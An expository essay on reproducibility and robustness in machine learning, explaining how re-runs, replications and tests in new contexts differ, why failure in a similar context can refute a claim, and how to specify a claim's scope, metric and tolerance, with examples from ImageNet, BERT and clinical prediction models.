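# Reproducibility as a test of robustness in machine learning: checking whether a result carries over to similar contexts

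## What counts as reproducing a machine-learning result

Reproducibility in machine learning is the degree to which researchers can obtain a published result again. The simplest check is to rerun the original program on the original data and compare the numbers. A much more demanding one is to apply the same method to patients in another country, or to photographs from another camera, and see whether the conclusion still holds. Robustness is the stability of a result under changes like these, so the second kind of check tests it in a way that rerunning the program does not. This matters in practice because hospitals, companies and other researchers rely on results outside the place and time of the original study.

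### What a test score estimates

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. A training algorithm sets those numbers using examples, each of which pairs inputs with a known answer, or label. For instance, an example might pair the text of an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". The trained model then assigns labels to emails that nobody has labelled. Its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right, and its error is the share it gets wrong.

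Scoring a model on its own training examples flatters it, since training can fit the peculiarities of those examples. The risk is greatest with small samples and complex models, according to the medical guide *Developing clinical prediction models*. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data, the test set, and score the model on that. Write f for the trained model and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) for the n test cases. The measured error is

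ê = (number of test cases with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n.

People want to know a model's expected error, e = P(f(X) ≠ Y), which is the probability that the model is wrong about a new case drawn from some distribution D. This distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs with each label. The measured error ê estimates e, assuming the n test cases are independent draws from the same D ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Under that assumption, ê equals e on average, and its typical deviation from e, the standard error, is √(e(1 − e)/n). A spam filter that mislabels 100 of 2,000 test emails has a measured error of 5% and a standard error of about half a percentage point, so its expected error is probably between 4% and 6%.

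Either half of the assumption, independence or identical distribution, can fail. If one sender contributed fifty near-identical messages, the test set holds less information than its size suggests. If the filter moves to another company, whose staff receive different mail, the distribution is no longer D. A larger test set narrows the interval around the error on D but doesn't measure the error on any other distribution. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* that research on generalisation, a model's performance beyond its training examples, usually assumes this i.i.d. relation between training and test data.

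### From the same files to a different population

The least demanding check uses the same code and the same data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on the 2019 reproducibility programme of the NeurIPS conference, reserves the word "reproducible" for this check. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) calls it "technical replicability". *What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016), which is about science in general, calls it "methods reproducibility".

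Running the same code on the same data can give different results because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's adjustable numbers. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite an experiment in which 16 training runs of one image-recognition network, with identical settings, ended at accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, can make every run give the same result. However, this repeats only one of the possible results, so a reader who sees only that result can't tell how much they vary.

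In a stricter check, a second team uses the same data but writes its own program from the published description. Pineau and colleagues see value in this even when the code is public, because mistakes in the original program don't carry over directly to the new one. They call work that passes this check "robust". In 2019, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues concede that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to reply, but the gap also suggests that many of the failures were due to the write-up rather than the finding.

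A check can also use new data. Testing on a fresh sample from the same population shows whether the result depended on which cases happened to be drawn the first time. The NeurIPS report calls a result that holds up "replicable". McDermott and colleagues use the term "statistical replicability", which also covers new random seeds and new splits of the data into training and test sets. Goodman and colleagues' "results reproducibility", where a new study using the same methods gets matching findings, belongs here too. The i.i.d. calculation applies to this kind of check. If the spam filter had an error of 9% on another 2,000 emails from the same company and period, something would be wrong with the original measurement.

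The most demanding check uses data from a different but related population. McDermott and colleagues call a result conceptually replicable if it holds under conditions that differ in detail but still match the description of the supposed effect. They argue that a result without this property depends on unobserved features of how the data arose, which will not recur in practice. They add that wider claims are harder to replicate this way because they must hold under more conditions. The NeurIPS report has no separate category for this check. It classifies checks only by whether the data and the analysis are the same or different, and uses "generalisable" when both differ. New emails from the same company and emails from a company on another continent therefore both count as different data.

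McDermott and colleagues annotated more than 300 machine-learning papers and found that about 19% of the health studies used more than one dataset, compared with 83% in computer vision and 66% in language processing. Using a second dataset does not by itself test whether a result carries over to similar contexts, but a study with only one dataset has few ways to test this.

Sense about Science USA's *What do we mean by “reproducibility”?* describes Goodman and colleagues' remaining term, inferential reproducibility, as whether two researchers who know exactly the same studies would draw the same conclusions from them. It does not fit on this scale because nothing about the experiment changes. Two readers could agree on the 5% error and still disagree about whether it justifies installing the filter at another company.

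### One word for different checks

Goodman and colleagues call the language of reproducibility "nonstandard and unsettled" across the sciences. Scientifically Sound's *Formalizing the definition of reproducibility and replicability* (2017) notes that a major initiative in psychology uses "reproducibility" for conducting an experiment again, including data collection, while in cancer biology the word refers to recalculating results from the same data and code. A cancer study can therefore be reproducible in its own field's sense even if no one has repeated the experiment. Computing has no settled usage either. Desai and colleagues show that some authors define "reproducibility" the way others define "replicability", and vice versa, and they cite a review of 34 definitions that found no agreed one.

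Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, would keep "reproducibility" for an independent repeat with the original data and set-up, and use "corroboration" for new evidence in favour of a hypothesis. The separation is sound. Too many authors use the one word for both, though, for a ruling to undo the habit, and it is safer to give each sense a name of its own:

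- Re-run reproducibility is getting the same result from the same code and data.
- Reproducibility in the wide sense means that the result holds when somebody changes conditions that the claim treats as irrelevant.

The result is what the study reports, which may be a score, a ranking of methods, or a conclusion that the researchers draw from scores or rankings. The claim is the statement that the result should support, including the contexts in which it should hold. A context is the set of conditions behind a result: population, data collection, labelling, software, metric and use. The original context is the one in which the researchers first obtained the result, and a new context is one to which the result should carry over. The result transfers if it holds in the new context within a tolerance, which is the largest difference from the original result that the testers agreed before the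 test to treat as no difference.

Robustness here means the stability of a specified result under specified changes in conditions. At a US National Academies workshop, Goodman similarly defined it as the resistance of findings or conclusions to minor or moderate changes in procedures and assumptions. Both definitions are broader than the NeurIPS sense of "robust", which covers only changes in the analysis.

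### What a successful re-run establishes

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, a study by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues for the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), provides the best evidence on re-runs of prominent AI papers. The team took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the thirty because those papers required new data or special hardware, and spent at most 40 working hours on each of the other 22. Seven of the 22 had public code and data, but the rest had only public data, so the team had to write the programs for those fifteen itself.

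The team counted an experiment as identical if the numbers matched, as consistent if the numbers differed but the same analysis led to the same conclusion, and as failed otherwise. Six papers were full successes, five were partial successes with a mix of matches and failures, six failed, and five yielded no result in the time available. Counting partial successes, the team reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%) and five of the fifteen with data only (33%), only one of which was a full success.

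These percentages are based on small counts. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for tables with few cases, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06 for the difference, so it could be due to chance. Researchers who publish their code may also be more careful in other ways. The label "full success" is generous, since one paper received it with only one of its ten experiments completed. The team found five cases where the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and four where the paper did not describe how the data had been divided. All nine cases were in papers that the team could not reproduce. Gaps in code documentation mattered much less when the code itself was available.

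A successful re-run shows that the description, the files and the reported numbers are consistent with one another. Gundersen and colleagues warn that unless someone checks the code, the numbers may not reflect a true finding even for the datasets used, because the program may contain errors or may not implement the method in the paper. None of the 22 attempts involved collecting new data, so the 86% figure does not measure how often these results would hold for a new sample, let alone in a new context.

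### How little of the literature concerns new data

Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers from 2017 onwards by their main concern and arrived at eight topics.

| Topic | Main concern | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The original authors get the result again with their own code and data | 12.9% |
| Reproducibility | A different team gets it with the authors' code and data | 16.8% |
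| Replicability | A different team gets it with other code, other data or both | 15.8% |
| Adaptability | The original code gives similar results on new or different data | 4.0% |
| Model selection | How to decide reliably which of several models is better | 19.8% |
| Label and data quality | Whether labelling is consistent and accurate | 4.0% |
| Meta and incentives | What motivates rigorous work | 13.9% |
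| Maintainability | Whether a system keeps working as people, code and data change | 12.9% |

Adaptability, the topic closest to transfer, accounts for four papers (4.0%). Raff and colleagues call this neglect one of the most glaring shortfalls in the field and mention that they have had trouble publishing such work themselves. Their survey included only papers presented as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, which makes the figure look starker than it otherwise might, because studies of changing data under other headings weren't counted. The 4.0% therefore measures how rarely people use "reproducibility" to mean adaptability. The survey also defines adaptability inconsistently, with the original authors doing the test in its table and a different team doing it in its text.

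The survey describes two such tests in which a modest change of task overturned a ranking of methods. The first concerns Thompson sampling, a way of choosing actions under uncertainty. Several refinements of it worked well in supervised learning, where every training example has a label, but the plain version beat them on tasks that required a sequence of decisions. In the second, researchers applied a prediction method to a new task without changing its settings. Later papers reported improvements over this untuned version, but all the improvements vanished when somebody tuned it properly.

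### Reproducibility and transportability in medicine

Medical researchers had already separated two of these checks by 1999, when Justice and colleagues published a scheme for judging prognostic systems, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome. *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* gives their definitions. A system is reproducible if it predicts accurately for new patients from the population it was developed on, and transportable if it predicts accurately for patients from "a different but plausibly related population". Even reproducibility in this sense requires new cases, which the NeurIPS report does not require. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) match reproducibility to what machine learning calls in-distribution generalisation, and transportability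 to out-of-distribution generalisation. A random split into training and test data can check only in-distribution generalisation.

Justice and colleagues also divided accuracy into calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the predicted probabilities are neither too high nor too low, and discrimination means that the system ranks patients correctly by risk. A model applied to new patients can keep one and lose the other. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe how EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over the period while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so calibration worsened. Discrimination showed no systematic decline. The c-statistic,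 the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

Discrimination can also fall. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models whose median c-statistic (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank. Some of the rest may reflect the tendency of development data to give inflated scores, rather than a failure of transportability.

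Medical authors often don't specify which kind of transportability they are testing. Alpers and Westphal read 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation, a test on patients from another place or time. Only 55.6% specifically described its goal or the type of transfer, while 25.6% were vague about it and the rest only discussed such a test as future work. Testing at a different hospital also doesn't guarantee a different context. According to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, an external validation tests only reproducibility if the new patients closely resemble those in the development data.

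## Why failure in a similar context refutes the original claim

Nobody installs a spam filter to sort the 2,000 emails in its test set, since those already have labels. The measured error of 5% matters because people expect something close to it on other mail. From this it follows that a failure in a similar context counts against the original claim, and not only against the new use:

1. People rely on a score outside the test that produced it.
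2. Anyone who does so assumes that the differences between the original context and the new one do not matter to the result.
3. If the result leaves its tolerance when only differences of that kind change, at least one of them does matter.
4. It already mattered when the researchers made the claim.
5. So the assumption was false when they made the claim, and the original score never justified relying on the result in contexts like the new one.

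The formula M(F) ∧ A → I, from Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), shows what the failure refutes. M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions that connect the scores with a wider conclusion, and I for that conclusion. If I turns out to be false and the measurement was sound, A must be false. The measurement still stands, because the filter did mislabel 100 of the 2,000 emails, but the failure refutes the assumption that this result carries over to another company's mail.

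Freiesleben and Zezulka look for assumptions that are sufficient for a conclusion but may not be necessary for it. Showing that one of these assumptions is false therefore removes support for the conclusion without proving that the result fails elsewhere. Observing a failure elsewhere is stronger evidence against the conclusion.

### A weakness that was there from the start

Sometimes a developer can rightly reply that the model was good and the world then changed. If spammers invent a new kind of message a year after the test, the filter's failure on it refutes the original claim only if the claim covered that later period. But suppose the filter recognises genuine mail by the signature that the original company adds to its messages, and mail that a second company received in the same week lacks this signature. Because the filter is a fixed function, training had already determined how it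 would label those messages. A test at the second company a year later would reveal a weakness that the filter has had since training.

For a similar reason, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, object to the habit of blaming disappointing results on "out-of-distribution" data. They trained BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, to find statements in research abstracts that link two proteins by phosphorylation, a chemical modification. On the test set, 62.5% of its positive predictions were correct. When experts checked 30 of its high-confidence predictions on other abstracts from the same database, only six were correct.

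To see what BioBERT relied on, the team fitted a much simpler model that used only common words and surface patterns, such as the distance between the two protein names. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the test set, the simple model's kappa was 0.55 when fitted to the correct labels and 0.73 when fitted to BioBERT's predictions. On the new abstracts, its kappa with BioBERT's predictions was 0.85. BioBERT was probably relying on surface patterns even in the test where it scored well.

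Elangovan and colleagues concede that such a correlation doesn't prove what caused the predictions. Part of the fall in precision may also be due to the rarity of phosphorylation statements, which made up one in eight cases in the test set but are probably less common in randomly chosen abstracts. When a category is rarer, a larger share of positive predictions are false alarms. But rarity would not explain why a few surface patterns predict BioBERT's output so well.

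### Which differences should not matter

Whether failure in a similar context refutes a claim depends on which differences the claim implies are irrelevant. In *Beyond Methods Reproducibility in Machine Learning*, Hancox-Li (2020) states the general criterion that a result must still hold when researchers alter conditions that "ought to be irrelevant to the claim". Reproducibility in the wide sense is the same criterion. The word "ought" matters because the content of the claim determines which conditions qualify, whether or not the original researchers thought of varying them.

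Hancox-Li applies the criterion to a 2018 study by Wang and Kosinski, in which an algorithm predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs. The photographs came from a dating website and from Facebook, but the hypothesis concerned faces in general. If the hypothesis is right, the source of a photograph should make no difference. If the accuracy vanished with photographs from elsewhere, it would have depended on something about the original sites, perhaps how their users present themselves. Hancox-Li finds that the published evidence does not rule this out. Rerunning the code can't rule it out either, because the same photographs would have the same peculiarities.

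Every model fails somewhere, but a failure refutes a claim only if the claim covers the context where the model failed. If a filter for English email fails on Finnish email, that refutes nothing, because nobody claimed it would work on Finnish. But if "similar" just means "slightly different", this reasoning might refute every claim in the field. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) analyse a simple neural network with random, untrained weights in its first layer and enough neurons to fit its training data exactly. For any one such network, they can construct a small constant shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error. That shift barely affects an independently trained network with the same test error, but they can construct a different shift that damages the second network.

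The researchers computed each damaging shift from the random weights of the network they were attacking. The result refutes the claim that such a network withstands every small shift. It refutes a narrower claim, about the shifts that occur when one laboratory's instruments replace another's, only if the damaging shift is among them. If a small change were enough to make two contexts similar, the result would refute the narrower claim for all these networks.

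This answer also lets the defender of a claim say, after each failure, that the claim never covered that context. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compare psychology with machine learning and conclude that published claims in both fields imply validity beyond the setting studied, but are often hard to refute because researchers leave key parts of the learning process unspecified. A narrower claim, even one limited to the place where the model is used, may well survive the failure, but it is a different claim and the original is still refuted.

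### What has to stay stable, and by how much

Educational testing has the same problem with exam scores. A pupil's marks on forty sums matter as evidence of how the pupil would do on other sums. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, says that almost all interpretations of test scores are valid only if the scores generalise, because almost all of them go beyond the observations made.

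This means only that a result must hold over whatever range the interpretation covers, which may not include similar contexts. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who quote the passage, first apply it to new cases from the same distribution. For other datasets they require a further inference, called extrapolation, which depends partly on performance being robust across related problems and distributions. They adopt Kane's comparison of such a chain of inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one inference fails, that can be enough to invalidate the conclusion, so a very precise score in the original context can't make up for a failure to extrapolate.

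Their notion of robustness comes from Freiesleben and Grote (2023), who treat it as a causal relation between a target and a modifier. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as an accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the source of the data. An intervention sets the modifier to a new value. The target T is robust to the modifier M, over a stated range R of values and with tolerance α, if

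d(T, T under do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in R,

where d measures the distance between two values of the target and do(M = m) means that somebody sets the modifier to m. The definition is causal because the aim is to learn what the change itself does. If a new hospital differs from the old one in its scanners, its patients and its record-keeping, a worse score there shows that something matters but not which of the three.

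ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that became the central benchmark of computer vision. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Here the modifier is the set of test photographs, and the intervention is to collect them again. If the target is a model's accuracy and the tolerance is 3%, the result is not robust, because the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. If the target is the ranking of the models, the result is robust, because the order stayed the same. The fall in accuracy was smaller for newer and more accurate models, which is evidence against the explanation that it came from years of tuning models to the old test set. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to subtle differences in data collection, which should be irrelevant to a claim about recognising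 objects.

Newer datasets show the same pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite LAIONet (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) and ImageNot (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2026), on which absolute scores dropped substantially while rankings remained stable. Six learning algorithms that had brought progress on ImageNet brought similar gains when Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on ImageNot. A drop in accuracy can therefore refute a claim about a score without refuting a claim about which method is better. For this reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka advise limiting inferences from ImageNet to rankings. That advice suits image classification, but rankings are not always safer, since the refinements of Thompson sampling lost to the plain version on a new kind of task.

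A failure in one similar context does not necessarily refute a claim about an average. Suppose the spam filter has an error of 4% at nineteen companies and 24% at a twentieth. Its average error is (19 × 4 + 24)/20 = 5%, so the bad result is compatible with the claim "about 5% on average across companies". It does refute the claim "about 5% at any company like these", which is the claim a manager at the twentieth company needed.

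A developer who retreats to the average faces another difficulty, which is that the original test covered only one company. If error rates vary between companies with standard deviation s, the result from one randomly chosen company typically deviates from the overall average by about

√(s² + e(1 − e)/n).

In this example s is 4.4 percentage points, almost nine times the filter's standard error of half a point, and testing more emails from the same company would not reduce s. One failure doesn't refute a claim about an average, though a single success was also very weak evidence for that claim.

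### Why the original test cannot show the weakness

Even a careful test often misses a weakness that was there from the start, and D'Amour and colleagues explain why. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The usual test compares models by their average error on that distribution, so it can't distinguish two models with the same average, however differently they behave on other data.

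Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and L the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows according to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/L) × I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/L. This difference is 0.3 per day both for β = 0.5 and L = 5 and for β = 0.4 and L = 10. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, and more counts from the same weeks would not distinguish them. Yet in the standard model the infected share of the population peaks at 1 − (1 + ln βL)/(βL), which is about 23% for the first pair and 40% for the second. Which pair the fitting program returns depends on an arbitrary choice, such as its starting values.

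The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test had no detectable correlation with its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

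The average fall of 56 points is far larger than the differences between the copies, so underspecification accounts for only a small part of this failure. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the conditions in training and use don't match and every copy tends to go wrong in the same way. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped to predict cancer in the original data, so using them raised a model's test score. With underspecification, the harmful dependence neither raises nor lowers the score, so in both cases the problem can't be detected from the score.

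A new camera is a more ordinary change than pixelation at full strength. The team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, with different random starting values for the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Discrimination varied more between the models on these images than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 such images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

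Choosing the model that did best on the original test may not help either. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The scores did about equally well on British test data but varied much more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was only 0.135.

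In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On held-out sentences from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer in 93.1% of cases.

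McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will label it as implied if it only checks whether the words of one sentence occur in the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A claim that the models recognise what follows from a sentence surely covers such pairs, and even the best model did poorly on them.

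The 100 models had solved the task in different ways despite their equal scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that those that did relatively well on such pairs used features of sentence structure, while the others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words.

Some variation between training runs is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two versions of BERT on another language task. For the smaller version, the error on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole data distribution was only 0.21 points. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. Noise on this scale could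 make two equally good runs score differently on the standard test set, but it couldn't produce a range from 0% to 66%.

The ResNet and BERT experiments are old, and their numbers don't indicate how often current models fail, but an average score can hide failures in models of any age.

### What a pass adds

If the assumptions are true, the result will hold in the new context, so a failure refutes the claim. A pass does not prove it, because the result may hold there for some other reason. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argues that "reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", and uses the speed of light to show how changes make a pass valuable. In 1671 Rømer found that the timing of the eclipses of Io, a moon of Jupiter, varied with the Earth's position in its orbit. He inferred that light takes time to travel, but many of his contemporaries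 preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its moons. Repeating his observations would not have ruled out those explanations. In 1729 Bradley reported small changes in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could also explain. Jupiter could not explain these changes, and most scientists were convinced that light takes time to travel.

Drummond concludes that a second experiment has more power the more it differs from the first. This is right when the result carries over, but a failure damages the claim most when almost nothing has changed. When a great deal has changed, a failure has many possible causes, and the claim may never have covered the new context. Drummond also goes too far in dismissing exact repetition as little more than a check for fraud, since attempts to re-run published AI experiments have exposed missing details and datasets that did not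 match the paper.

Success in a similar context removes only the reasons for distrust that the changed conditions could have exposed. If doctors at a second clinic also draw ink around suspicious lesions, the skin-lesion network will succeed there too, and the test won't reveal that the network depends on the ink. Success under one change also doesn't imply success under another, so a model that works with an unfamiliar camera may still fail with unfamiliar patients. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, the networks that performed best on one kind of image damage were not detectably better on the others.

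## Stating the claim and the contexts it covers

Suppose that hospital A, an invented hospital with invented numbers, has a model that predicts on a patient's admission whether the stay will exceed five days. Its developers tested the model on 1,000 patients whose records they had held back from training. The model was right about 630 of the 700 surgical patients, an accuracy of 0.90, and about 210 of the 300 medical patients, whose treatment did not involve surgery, an accuracy of 0.70. Its overall accuracy was

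0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84,

with a standard error of about 0.012.

"The model is 84% accurate" is a fair description of this test, but results from another hospital couldn't refute it, because it is only about this test. The developers want to make the broader claim that the model is at least 75% accurate at comparable hospitals. That claim could turn out to be false, but before anyone can test it, the developers must settle what should carry over, which conditions may change, how to measure the result, and how much worse it may get.

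### What should carry over

The word "model" is ambiguous. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, separate a machine-learning system into the training sample, the training engine that adjusts the model's parameters to fit the sample, and the resulting learned model. Hospital A could send hospital B the learned model, relying on a claim about that model. It could instead send only the training engine for B to run on its own patients' records, relying on a claim about the method.

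Either claim can be true without the other. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) suggest in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that what one hospital learns about preparing data, training, testing and monitoring may help another hospital even if the trained model fails there. The reverse case came up in the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*. One reader imagined a program that, like AlphaGo, plays the board game Go, but that trains successfully with only one random seed. Another replied that new matches against people would test the claim that the program beats top players. Dependence on the seed would instead refute a claim about the training algorithm.

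A ranking of methods can also carry over. Hullman distinguishes finding some machine-learning model that beats logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on one dataset from showing that a type of model beats it on a type of task. Only the second claim extends to other data. Her post describes how Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four political-science papers in which machine learning had beaten logistic regression at predicting civil wars. They reproduced all four rankings from the original code and data, but all four analyses contained leakage: the models had used information they should not have had, such as data from the test set. After they corrected the errors, machine learning outperformed logistic regression in only one paper.

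Finally, a conclusion can carry over even when the scores do not. Hospital A's developers might conclude from scores of 0.90 for surgical patients and 0.70 for medical patients that long stays are easier to predict in the surgical group. If hospital B's scores were 0.80 and 0.60, that conclusion would still hold there, although both scores would be 0.10 lower.

### Conditions, metric and tolerance

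The civil-war papers show why a claim must specify what information the model may use. Hospital A's model may use only what staff record on admission, because a later entry, such as a second operation, would reveal the outcome. The claim should also define a long stay and name the software. And it should specify that staff don't act on the predictions during the test, since they might discharge a patient early because the model predicted a long stay, which would make the prediction wrong.

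The conditions left free to vary determine how widely the claim applies. Fixing more of them makes the claim harder to refute but less useful. If the developers fix the brand of record-keeping system, a failure with another brand does not refute the claim, but hospitals that use the other brand cannot rely on it. Leaving a condition free also needs some justification. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (2024) similarly argues that researchers who want to extend a causal mechanism beyond a small, uniform sample should give reasons for thinking it is stable across populations.

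Whether a claim carries over can depend on the metric. According to Van Calster and colleagues, calibration is usually more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of place and time, so a claim about predicted probabilities may fail where a claim about ranking patients by risk succeeds. A program can also have high accuracy without being useful. At a hospital where 80% of patients leave within five days, a program that predicts a short stay for everybody has an accuracy of 0.80. Hospital A's claim is therefore only about accuracy, and a claim about usefulness would require a comparison with such a program.

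The tolerance should depend on how the model will be used. Suppose Hospital A's developers allow a fall of 0.09, from 0.84 to 0.75, because bed planning still benefits at 0.75. They set no upper limit, since a better result would harm nobody. Van Calster and colleagues criticise two common substitutes for this reasoning, which are to declare a model validated if its c-statistic exceeds a round number such as 0.7, or if the 95% confidence interval from the new test includes the original value.

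The second rule is easier to pass with a small test. Suppose we apply it to accuracy and the model gets 37 of 50 new patients right. The accuracy is 0.74, with an interval from about 0.62 to 0.86, so the model passes. If it gets 740 of 1,000 right, the accuracy is the same, but the interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.77 and the model fails. Calling a model "validated" doesn't make the claim clear either, because, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) notes, researchers use "validation" inconsistently and without a clear definition.

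Hospital A's claim now has these parts:

| Part | Hospital A's choice |
|---|---|
| What carries over | The trained model, unchanged |
| Fixed conditions | Information available on admission, the five-day definition, the software, staff not acting on predictions |
| Free conditions | The hospital, its staff and its patients, including the share who have surgery |
| Metric | Accuracy |
| Tolerance | A fall of up to 0.09, to no less than 0.75 |

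The claim is that the model's expected accuracy is at least 0.75 at every comparable hospital, so a single comparable hospital with a lower expected accuracy refutes it. A separate argument is needed to establish which hospitals are comparable and how much their share of surgical patients may differ.

### Five types of claim

Most published papers are about methods or hypotheses rather than one hospital's model. Hancox-Li lists five types of claim that they make. Re-run reproducibility is the minimum for all five, but most need more:

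- A claim of method superiority is that a new method beats others on some class of problems. Testing it takes a representative sample of those problems. It also means varying the computing power and the effort spent on tuning, because a method can win simply because its authors tuned it more thoroughly than its rivals.
- A claim about theoretical virtues adds that a particular component explains the advantage. Researchers should add and remove that component in several ways and see whether performance changes with it.
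- A proof of concept is a claim that a method could be useful for a type of problem. Hancox-Li thinks re-run reproducibility can be enough here, since the claim promises little about other data.
- A scientific hypothesis uses a model's success as evidence about nature or society. In one of the examples, Tran and colleagues linked variables that a neural network had learned to the responses of smell receptors. Others could test the finding with a physical experiment, with other datasets, or with other measures of how people perceive smells.
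- A claim about predictability uses a model's accuracy to estimate how predictable something is. If the claim concerns poverty as it appears in one set of satellite images, a re-run is enough. If it concerns poverty in aerial images generally, the test needs other images.

The satellite example shows that the type of claim alone doesn't determine the test. Readers can interpret the same paper as making either the narrow claim or the wide one, and Hancox-Li notes that publishing norms don't require authors to choose. One remedy would be for authors to state the scope in a preregistration, a plan published before they have results. They could then no longer narrow the claim after a failure.

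Hancox-Li is too lenient about proofs of concept. A re-run repeats any leakage in the original analysis, so it can reproduce a high score from a method that has never worked on unseen data. Even the claim that a method could be useful requires somebody to check that the original test was sound.

Hancox-Li says the list is incomplete, and hospital A's claim isn't on it. The developers claim more than that their method could work, but they don't claim that it beats others. Hancox-Li also suggests that research with higher risks for society should meet stricter standards, which does apply to them. A model that allocates ventilators should have a smaller tolerance than one that plans beds.

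### When the score changes but the claim survives

One paper usually makes several claims, and a replication can refute some of them while supporting others. In *From Model Performance to Claim*, Kou (2024) therefore distinguishes model performance replicability ("getting the same performance in a replication study") from claim replicability ("making the same research claim in a replication study").

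Kou imagines a study of a program that detects misinformation. The study claims that the program outperforms existing ones, with an accuracy of 95%. It also claims that the program is the first to significantly reduce the workload of human moderators, because it is interpretable, meaning people can understand how it reaches its verdicts. A replication finds an accuracy of only 85%. The moderators still save time, though less than in the original study, because they have more errors to make up for. Kou concludes that the performance did not replicate but the claim about workload did, and that judging the study by the program's accuracy alone would unfairly deny its value.

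The distinction is useful, but the example sets no threshold for a "significant" saving. Without one, we can't tell whether the saving that remains is significant now that the program's errors have tripled, from 5 in every 100 items to 15. If the claim had been that the program saves at least 30% of moderators' time, a replication that found a saving of 10% would have refuted it. The claim about performance also has two parts, the accuracy of 95% and the ranking above rival programs. An accuracy of 85% counts against the first part, but the ranking would still hold if the rival programs scored 80% in the same replication.

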